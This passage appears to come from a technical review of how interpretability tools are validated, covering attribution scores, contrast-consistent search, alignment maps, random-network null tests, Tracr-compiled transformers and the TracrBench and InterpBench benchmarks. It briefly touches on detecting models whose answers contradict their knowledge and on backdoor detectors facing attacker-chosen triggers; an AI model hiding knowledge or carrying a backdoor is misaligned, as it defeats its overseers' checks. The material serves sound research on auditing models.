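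The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the bent models. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of the inference that fails, in which researchers took near-zero SHAP scores to mean that an entry criterion for clinical trials had no effect on patients' survival.

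Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show whether training on real data ever produces such awkward models, so they trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They then used SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The SHAP scores were estimates, so these tests alone could not rule out noise as the cause. But the theorem applies to exact scores, so better estimates would not guarantee better predictions.

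All of these methods still give the right answer if the model is linear, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. In other cases, the user can skip the scores and query the model directly, changing the feature many times and watching the output. As long as there is a limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of missing an effect approaches zero as the number of queries grows, so any remaining errors are estimation failures. For ten features, such as the pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

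### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to find what a language model knows, even if its answers contradict that knowledge. It uses no labels, because nobody has a list of what a model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced CCS on the grounds that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to share.

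For each yes-or-no question, the experimenter appends "Yes" to make one text, $x^+$, and "No" to make another, $x^-$, and records the model's activations on both. A probe assigns each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training minimises this loss, summed over the questions:

$$[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything.

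Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than knowledge can also minimize this loss. For any property of questions, such as having an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term becomes $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second is the square of the smaller of $h$ and $1 - h$, which is also 0, so a detector of even letter counts achieves the lowest possible loss.

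They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be turned into a detector of any property without changing its loss. The conversion only replaces $p$ with $1 - p$ on the questions where the probe's answer differs from the desired one.

Both proofs assume that the probe can output any value for any question. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to express most of these detectors, and training may not find the ones it can express. The theorems refute the argument that a low loss implies knowledge, but only experiments can show what CCS learns in practice.

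Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Normally, the probes learned whether a review was positive. Then they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy. Other probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did not. When the prompts included a review opinion from a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies, but did not give her answer to the question. Nearly half the probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies.

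A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer. More reviews would not have helped CCS, since half of them would still have ended in "Banana".

Collin Burns, one of the developers of CCS, had argued that only a few features would resemble knowledge in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. For the same reason, they doubt that adding more consistency conditions would solve the problem. Labels would narrow the answers, but the labels would have to record what the model knows, which is especially hard to establish if it knows things people don't.

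They point out that their result about Alice is also ambiguous. The probe may track her opinion, or it may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

To measure IIA, researchers must decide which part of the network corresponds to each step of the proposed algorithm. Networks often spread one value over many neurons, so researchers first learn an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of variables. They swap one of these variables between two runs, then convert the result back into activations. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, allows any reversible map, but most researchers use linear ones.

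In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers by summing the last two first, but a researcher wrongly guesses that it starts with the first two. The activations on 1, 2, 3 still determine the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute 1 + 2 itself and store the result in one of its variables. When the researcher replaces that result with the 9 from a run on 4, 5, 6, the map converts the altered variables into activations that make the network output 9 + 3 = 12. The IIA is perfect, although the network never computed the sum of the first two numbers.

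The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. At each layer, one variable holds the value that the algorithm requires, spare variables preserve the information about earlier steps, and the remaining layers produce the algorithm's output. This is possible under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
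- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second one if we ignore rounding. The argument doesn't depend on a sample, so unrestricted IIA has an oracle failure if the target is the algorithm the network uses.

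A perfect map could exist and still be impossible to learn, so the researchers also trained maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, meaning that the vectors are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. On a small trained network, linear maps matched the expected algorithm well in early layers and worse in the third, which suggested where the network carried out the computation. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so that pattern disappeared. When the same network had random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% on this yes-or-no task.

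They then tried language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Non-linear maps achieved near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. Untrained models cannot do this task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the failure also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover.

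The proof doesn't apply when the map is restricted to linear functions, and in the largest model the IIA of linear maps rose during training along with the model's performance. But strong evidence suggests that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so a linear map may miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. The IIA of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

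Another fix is to require the maps to generalise. The non-linear map's IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

Supporters of causal abstraction value it for other reasons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language that should keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internals. Supporters have also answered an earlier criticism that swapping part of a layer can change the output by activating a parallel pathway. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the reply is that such illusions may come from how the critics evaluated the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. The reply does not address the objection that the map itself can perform the algorithm's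 computation. The theory can still define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, but a high IIA is weak evidence that a network does so unless the researcher justifies the choice of map.

### Restricting the answers or adding tests

Limiting alignment maps to linear functions reduces the number of possible answers. A validator can also keep the same set of possible answers and test them more strictly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that has one binary input. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

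Suppose a circuit counts as correct if it gives the right output after every node outside it is set to 0. Then A alone, B alone and the pair all pass. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair, but A and B play identical roles, so there is no sensible basis for choosing between them. An extra intervention rules out B alone, because when the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone, which leaves only the pair.

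If at least one candidate is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set of candidates that pass every test. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can run a tool on a randomised network even when its criterion is too complex to analyse in a proof. The name "dead salmon" comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

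*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. It runs 300 film reviews through the network and applies two standard analyses to look for sentiment in the activations. The first reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation and correlates each direction with the sentiment label. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. The second trains a probe on each layer, and the probes predicted sentiment better than chance.

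The proposed remedy is to compare each result with a null, a set of networks that lack the mechanism. The researcher randomises the network $B$ times and runs the complete method on each copy. If $k$ copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is $(k + 1)/(B + 1)$. The smallest possible p-value is just under 5% with 20 copies and about 1% with 100.

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies for each:

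| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Much better in every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Coordinates of a place | Pythia-160M | Much better, even from the raw embeddings | Final layers better |

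The sentiment result does not prove that BERT's training was irrelevant. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The outer layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words at the input) and remains after passing through random layers, so the useful quantity is how much the trained network adds.

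The choice of null therefore determines what the comparison tests. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. In the test on places, the copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, so the comparison measured what those layers contribute. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations and labels are associated. The method needs no retraining, and some nulls need at most one run of the network, so compute is rarely a good reason to skip it.

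### What a false positive means

The two findings in random BERT have different causes. If 100 unrelated directions are each tested at the 5% level, about five will look significant by chance. More data does not lower that number, because the correlation needed for significance shrinks along with the chance correlations. But the exact correlations would be zero, so this is an estimation failure, and correcting for the number of tests fixes it. The uncorrected analysis was included deliberately, and its weak correlations are not expected to survive a correction.

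The probe probably can predict sentiment, because reviews contain words such as "awful" and "wonderful", and random layers scramble this information without destroying it. More reviews would only confirm this. The tool is right if its target is whether sentiment can be read from the activations, but it has an oracle failure if the target is whether the network computes sentiment.

A flexible tool can also learn the task by itself, as the non-linear alignment maps did. Testing it on new examples of the same kind helps to diagnose this. If the score collapses, the tool memorised its training data, which is an estimation failure. If the score holds up, the tool has found a rule that works, but either the network or the tool could be applying it. Running the tool on randomised networks, or directly on the inputs, helps to distinguish the two. A tool that scores equally well there gives no evidence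 about what the trained network computes, however many examples it gets.

A tool that never reports anything passes every null test, so a validator also needs cases where there is something to find. The test also can't distinguish between two incompatible explanations if both fit the trained network better than they fit random ones. Méloux and colleagues' small networks show how many such explanations there can be. Likewise, a sparse autoencoder may do better on a trained network than on a random one without having found the features the network uses.

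### The claim and the quantity measured

Whether the probe on random BERT failed depends on what its user claims. To compare a claim with its evidence, Joshi and colleagues place both on a three-rung ladder devised by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the rungs are:

1. **Association:** do certain activations predict refusal?
2. **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
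3. **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues call this gap a rung mismatch. They distinguish it from an identification gap, where the evidence is on the right rung but fits several answers. Unrestricted IIA has an identification gap because incompatible algorithms can all score perfectly, even though the scores come from real interventions.

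The remedy may be a different experiment or a more modest claim. For example, if adding a vector to a model's activations reliably makes the model more honest, a researcher has shown a way to control its output. To show that the vector is the model's own representation of honesty, the researcher would also need evidence that it works on other kinds of prompts, affects little else, and plays the expected part in the rest of the computation.

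Joshi and colleagues used the ladder in their pilot study of 186 claims, assigning each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording. They counted "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention and "encodes" as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of claims. The gap was one rung in 41.1% of claims, typically because a paper used activation patching and then described "the circuit", which implies there is only one. It was two rungs in 12.4%, as when a paper describes a probing result as what a model "encodes". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

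These figures depend heavily on how one reads a few common words. If the word "the" and some conventional verbs don't count as signs of a strong claim, the rate falls to 47%. Hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial annotations, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims again. Their agreement on the wording was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they may share biases from similar training data. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the study as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable, because it measures how readers could interpret the wording and does not check the findings.

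Joshi and colleagues argue that a tool's success on a test task is weak evidence about other tasks unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the data changed. They are arguing against the pragmatic view, which judges a tool by its success on practical tasks. That view is reasonable for a tool used only on inputs like those in its validation. A backdoor detector can't be assumed to meet that condition, because whoever plants the backdoor also chooses the trigger.

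## Testing on transformers compiled from known programs

Researchers can write a short program and convert it directly into the weights of a transformer. This gives a tool a known mechanism to find, whereas a randomised network has none. Because the transformer is not trained, the program is a record of how it works, which the small XOR networks lacked. Many of these transformers are also small enough to run on every possible input.

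### From a program to a transformer

For each position in its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds its results to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a programming language around these two kinds of layer. In their language, RASP, every value is a sequence as long as the input. A program starts with the tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences from them:

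- Element-wise operations change each position on its own. Comparing each token of "x a c x" with "x" gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
- *Select* compares every position with every other and records which ones each position should read.
- *Aggregate* averages a sequence over the positions that each position reads.

This program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", counting the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
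so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns such programs into transformers. The compiler first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each one could produce. It then converts each element-wise operation into a feed-forward layer, which works as a lookup table for categories and approximates the function for numbers. Each pair of select and aggregate becomes an attention head. Select determines how much attention each position pays to the others, and aggregate determines what the head copies and where it writes the result. The compiler multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the selected positions share the attention almost exactly equally and the rest get practically none. Any position that selects nothing attends to a start marker at the beginning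 of the input.

Finally, Tracr arranges these parts in layers and reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable. A numerical variable gets one direction, and a categorical variable gets one for each possible value. The compiled fraction program uses 14 directions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and the answer. Tracr's transformers always alternate between attention and feed-forward layers, so the compiled program has two of each, although the first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing.

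On the input "x a c x", the two working layers produce these values:

| Position | Token | Feed-forward layer writes `is_x` | Attention head averages | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own direction, as compiled models do. They often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A tool could pass a test on a compiled model only because the variables have separate directions. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the directions, which hides the variables without changing the computation. A validator can run the tool on both the original and rotated versions. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) similarly compares descriptions of the same compiled computation in two sets of coordinates, using all 243 possible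 inputs, and concludes that the choice of coordinates determines which measurements are needed.

### Scoring every input

A vocabulary of five tokens and a maximum input length of five give 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 possible inputs. Activation patching needs two inputs of the same length, which makes 10,172,525 ordered pairs. A transformer this small can process them all, so a validator can compute every patching score over all the pairs, apply the tool's selection rule to the scores and compare the result with the compiled circuit. If they match, the validator can then repeat the test on samples of different sizes, where any new mismatch is an estimation failure.

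A small sample may miss one connection in the fraction program, and even exact scores miss another. The first carries `is_x` from the feed-forward layer to the attention head. Patching it with values from a second input makes the transformer give the second input's answer. The output stays the same only if both inputs have "x" in the same places. Two random inputs match in this way at any one position with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so a test on one random pair of five-token inputs would miss the connection with probability 0.68⁵, or about 15%. The probability falls to 2% with two pairs and about 1 in 15,000 with five.

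The second connection carries the token positions from the input to the attention head. All inputs of the same length have the same positions, so patching this connection changes nothing in any of the ten million pairs, and its exact score is 0. Yet the head needs the positions to determine which tokens came earlier. Setting the connection to zero instead makes all attention scores equal. On "x a c x", the head then averages over all five positions, including the start marker, and outputs 2/5 at every position.

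### ACDC and the choice of ablation

This connection caused a problem in an early test of circuit finders on compiled models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from a network's output. At each component, it removes the incoming connections one at a time by overwriting their values. If a removal worsens the chosen measure of performance by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out; otherwise, it puts it back.

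Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the fraction program and on a program that reverses a list. They took the correct circuits to have 10 and 15 connections. They overwrote connections with either zero or values from another input, chosen by shuffling the dataset. They measured performance by the distance between the correct output and the circuit's output.

They compared ACDC with two older methods adapted for circuit finding. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and HISP ranks components by an approximate importance score. Each method ran at many settings, from strict to lenient. The table shows the area under the curve that plots correct connections found against false alarms, where 1 is perfect:

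| Method | Fraction, other input | Fraction, zero | Reverse, other input | Reverse, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

A method that scores below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve pessimistically. For example, a method that always returned three of the 15 correct connections and no wrong ones would score 0.2. Their main text ranks ACDC first on the reversal task, which contradicts the 0.200 in their table.

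When ACDC overwrote connections with zeros, it found both circuits at every threshold above 0. It did badly with values from other inputs, and a validator who had run only that version might have concluded that ACDC's logic was wrong. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) traced the problem to the answer key. The listed circuit for the fraction program includes the connection that carries positions, which matters only if the experimenter overwrites it with zeros. Miller and colleagues made new answer keys containing the connections needed when values come from other inputs, and changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score connections instead of components. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

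Conmy and colleagues report randomising the positions because they had noticed that other inputs leave them unchanged. This does not fit the explanation above, since randomising the positions should have made the connection matter. Either the runs in their tables did not include this step, or something else also lowered the scores.

Whether ACDC failed depends on the target. If the target is everything the program uses, overwriting a component's values with those from other inputs gives an oracle failure, because it can't detect information that is the same in every input. If the target is only what distinguishes one input from another, ACDC was right and the answer key had a label error. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of prompts without also specifying how the experimenter removes a component's information (the ablation).

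The same problem affects trained models, which have no known program to check a circuit against. Miller and colleagues re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that works out which person in a sentence receives something. Its discoverers had found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Other reasonable ways of testing it gave figures above 100% or below 0%. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several checks instead of one score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

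Perfect scores on these two programs also do little to show which circuit finder is better. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced a method that learns which connections to keep, and it too recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. On the GPT-2 small task, using 200 examples and circuits of the same size, its circuit's outputs differed from the full model's by a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's.

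### Other label errors

A compiled model can contain parts that its output does not need. Tracr uses simple rules to list the values a variable can take, and the list may include values that never occur. The transformer then has directions and neurons that no input uses. If the answer key included everything the compiler created, a tool that correctly left out these unused parts would score too low.

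The programmer can also write an unnecessary step. Suppose the fraction program has a safeguard that returns 0 for inputs longer than ten tokens, but the programmer compiles it for inputs of up to five. The transformer may use an extra head to count the tokens, although no count from one to five affects the answer. Swapping values between permitted inputs can never reveal that head. Here too, a validator can check the exact score of every component on the answer key and investigate any that score 0 before testing the tool.

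Making a compiled model more realistic can introduce a different label error. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream by training a single matrix that maps its directions into a smaller space, leaving all other weights fixed. The fraction program worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model mostly kept separate directions for `is_x` and the answer, but it dropped the irrelevant tokens and its position features overlapped.

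They then compressed a program that sorts numbers. Its accuracy was almost perfect, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction, even though training penalized departures from the original outputs. The original stores each number's destination as a category, with one direction per position. The compressed version seems to store it as a quantity along a single direction. A tool that reported this correctly would be marked wrong if it were checked against the original program.

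### Using compiled models to check the checks

Compiled circuits can also show whether a test of circuits is too strict. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three statistical tests for an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given example.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
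- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit matters more than irrelevant ones added at random.

The compiled circuits of the fraction and reversal programs passed all three tests, which shows that a circuit can pass them. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and two passed none. However, the null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Running the tests on every input would show whether the compiled circuits passed only because the sample was too small.

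Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, used complete enumeration to study when interventions can identify a mechanism. He compiled two programs for the same rule, which checks whether the previous token is "a" and the current one is "b". One program applies the rule directly and the other breaks it into steps. They give the same answers at all 98 positions in the 30 possible inputs, so they can't be told apart by their outputs.

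Lžičař then looked at four intermediate steps in these programs, each of which uses two directions in the residual stream. He removed the compiler's pair and measured how the output changed. He then tried to reproduce that change by strengthening or weakening the two directions in each candidate pair, fitting the amounts on three quarters of the inputs and testing them on the rest. The error was practically 0 for the compiler's pair and at least 0.67 for other pairs that the compiler had labelled. The best of 500 random pairs had an error between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the step.

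The compiler's pair of directions was bound to do well because the target was the change caused by removing it, so the ties are more informative. At the final output step, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. At three of the four intermediate steps, the compiler's pair lost its advantage when Lžičař let the two directions in each pair mix instead of adjusting them separately. Because the test covered every input, these interventions do not identify the compiler's directions in those cases.

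### TracrBench

Two or three compiled programs are too few to estimate how often a method fails, and writing RASP programs by hand is slow. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs and their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, but a few use many more, up to 43.

Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write the programs, and wrote the rest themselves. With 20 example programs in the prompt and five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo solved 57 of 101 test programs. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, and they suggest the gap arose because it had seen little RASP in training. They expected later models to do better, but no rerun with current models seems to have been published.

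The following checks are useful no matter who writes the programs. Each program had to run without errors and match a Python version on 1,000 random inputs. It then had to pass Tracr's validator, which rejects certain programs that the compiler does not convert faithfully, and compile successfully. Finally, the compiled transformer had to match the program on the same 1,000 inputs, which guards against one kind of label error, where the transformer does not carry out its program.

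The programs take inputs of up to ten tokens. With a vocabulary of five, there are about 12 million possible inputs, which a small transformer can process, but roughly 100 trillion pairs for patching. An exact patching test would therefore require recompiling the programs for shorter inputs. The collection's programs can also be used to train networks that imitate compiled ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports doing this with 30 of the programs, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

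### Whether the results carry over

Thurnherr and Scheurer acknowledge that compiled weights are sparser and simpler than any that training is likely to produce, so a method that works on them may fail on trained models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats this concern. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend using compiled models to test methods but not to develop them. They also argue that a method capable of interpreting trained transformers should be able to interpret compiled ones, so the model's complexity can't explain a method's failure on a compiled model.

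This reply is strong for circuit finders, which are meant to work on any network of connected components. It is weaker for methods that depend on something compiled models lack, a possibility Lindner and colleagues raise. For example, an uncompressed compiled model has no overlapping features for a feature extractor to separate, and compiled models can't hold the conversations that some auditing tools rely on. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar" for a tool.

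Compiled programs also lack some structures that make language models hard to analyze. A RASP program maps each input to a definite output, while many circuits in language models only raise or lower the probability of certain words. In GPT-2 small, ACDC tended to miss attention heads that lower the probability of the right answer. It found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that were not in the known circuit. The fraction and reversal programs have no such heads, so a perfect score on them could not have revealed this weakness.

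Some evidence suggests that compiled and trained models are more alike than their weights make them look. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of their RASP program. But they had trained it to copy those patterns as well as to give the right answers, so the match is weak evidence about ordinary training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers simple programs from small trained transformers. Where this succeeds, a compiled model is a reasonable stand-in for the trained model's algorithm, but not for how training arranges that algorithm in the weights.

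Newer compilers address some of Tracr's limits. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) mentions two alternatives, ALTA and PSL, and trains an existing language model to include a compiled algorithm. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) finds that such compilers still handle only small programs and a narrow range of operations.

Tracr's transformers also differ in design from current language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that Tracr relies on fixed position labels, constant terms in the feed-forward layers and a residual stream that nothing rescales, and that many modern models have none of these. The paper instead writes exact circuits into pretrained language models without training, by changing very few of their weights. A circuit finder would then have to pick out a known circuit among ordinary trained weights. The validator would still have to check that the model uses the inserted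 circuit, because a pretrained model may already do the same task another way.

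## Testing on trained transformers with a planted circuit

*INTERPBENCH* (2024) trained transformers to solve tasks in a prescribed way, so that the weights come from gradient descent and the circuit is known in advance. Compiled transformers also have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of ordinarily trained transformers. Nobody knows the circuit of an ordinarily trained transformer for certain, even in well-studied cases such as the circuit GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. When Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues overwrote each component of GPT-2 small with its value from another input, some components outside the published circuit affected the output more than some inside it.

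### How to train a circuit into a network

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) provides the starting point, interchange intervention training (IIT). The trainer writes a program and assigns each step to a component of the network. Training then applies the same swaps used to measure IIA, and penalises the network whenever a swap changes its output differently from how it changes the program's output.

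Write $H(b)$ for the program's output on an input $b$, and $N(b)$ for the network's. Let $H_v(b,s)$ be the program's output on $b$ when step $v$ takes the value it has on another input $s$, and let $N_c(b,s)$ be the network's output after the matching swap in component $c$. If $\pi(v)$ is the component assigned to step $v$, and $\ell$ measures how far apart two outputs are, the first two losses are:

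$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \ell\big(H(b),\, N(b)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(H_v(b,s),\, N_{\pi(v)}(b,s)\big)$$

The previous section's fraction program returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 on "x a c x". Suppose the trainer assigns `is_x` to a feed-forward layer and replaces that layer's output with the output it gives on "a a x c". With the same swap made to `is_x`, the program would return 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the second loss trains the network to return those values too.

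These two losses do not test whether components with no assigned step affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a three-node network in which only one node has an assigned step. Suppose that node A computes $3x + 2$, the unassigned nodes B and C compute $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of all three. On the input 1, the network returns 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Swapping in A's value from the input 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which also matches the program. But swapping in B's value from the input 4 instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the output even though the answer key omits it.

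Gupta and colleagues' stricter version, strict IIT, adds a third loss. It swaps an unassigned component $u$ and penalises any departure from the right answer:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(H(b),\, N_u(b,s)\big)$$

The matching measure is strict IIA, the proportion of such swaps that leave the network's output unchanged:

$$\text{SIIA} = \Pr\big[N_u(b,s) = N(b)\big]$$

Several unassigned components had large effects on the output in networks trained without the extra loss, but nearly all of those effects were close to zero in networks trained with it.

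### InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 transformers trained this way. For 85 of them, the circuit came from a program compiled with Tracr, and 59 of those programs came from TracrBench. The last one solves the indirect-object task (completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary") using a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. The networks usually have more attention heads than their compiled counterparts, so some heads have no step assigned to them.

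Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on validation data. Many of the 69 models they added later fall slightly short. For example, a network that counts how often each token occurs has a strict IIA of 99.6%.

Planted networks have much more natural-looking weights than compiled ones. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's weight histogram with that of an ordinarily trained network and found a KL divergence of 0.16 for the planted network and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with average values, and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for planted networks and 0.57 for compiled ones.

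The planted networks are still unusual in other respects. Each performs a single small task, so there is little reason for its features to overlap, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not use the collection to test sparse autoencoders. They also noticed that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies were perfect. The small gradients matter for any tool that relies on them.

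### How the circuit finders scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit finders on the 16 main models: ACDC, two versions of Subnetwork Probing (one scores components and the other scores connections), edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP uses a single gradient, while EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two values. In the first section's example of a squared value, the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 1, which gives the exact effect that EAP misses.

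ACDC came out ahead, though not of everything:

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher on a randomly drawn pair of results | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing (connections) | 54% | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork Probing (components) | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC beats both versions of Subnetwork Probing and is as good as EAP-IG, but their data support a weaker claim. Comparing five methods in pairs makes ten comparisons, and a p-value of 0.028 is not significant after correcting for that many. Finding no difference on 16 models also does not show that two methods are equally good. It is safer to treat the top three as tied.

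Conmy and colleagues' earlier tests on two compiled programs did not show as clear a difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. The planted circuits were also harder to find than the compiled ones. In all but five cases, ACDC identified connections at least as well in the compiled version of a program as in the planted version.

EAP's poor result looks like approximation error, since averaging over more gradients largely fixed it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on 16 InterpBench cases, EAP-IG still added an average of 0.54 wrong connections and missed 1.65 correct ones. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, added 0.44 and missed 1.90.

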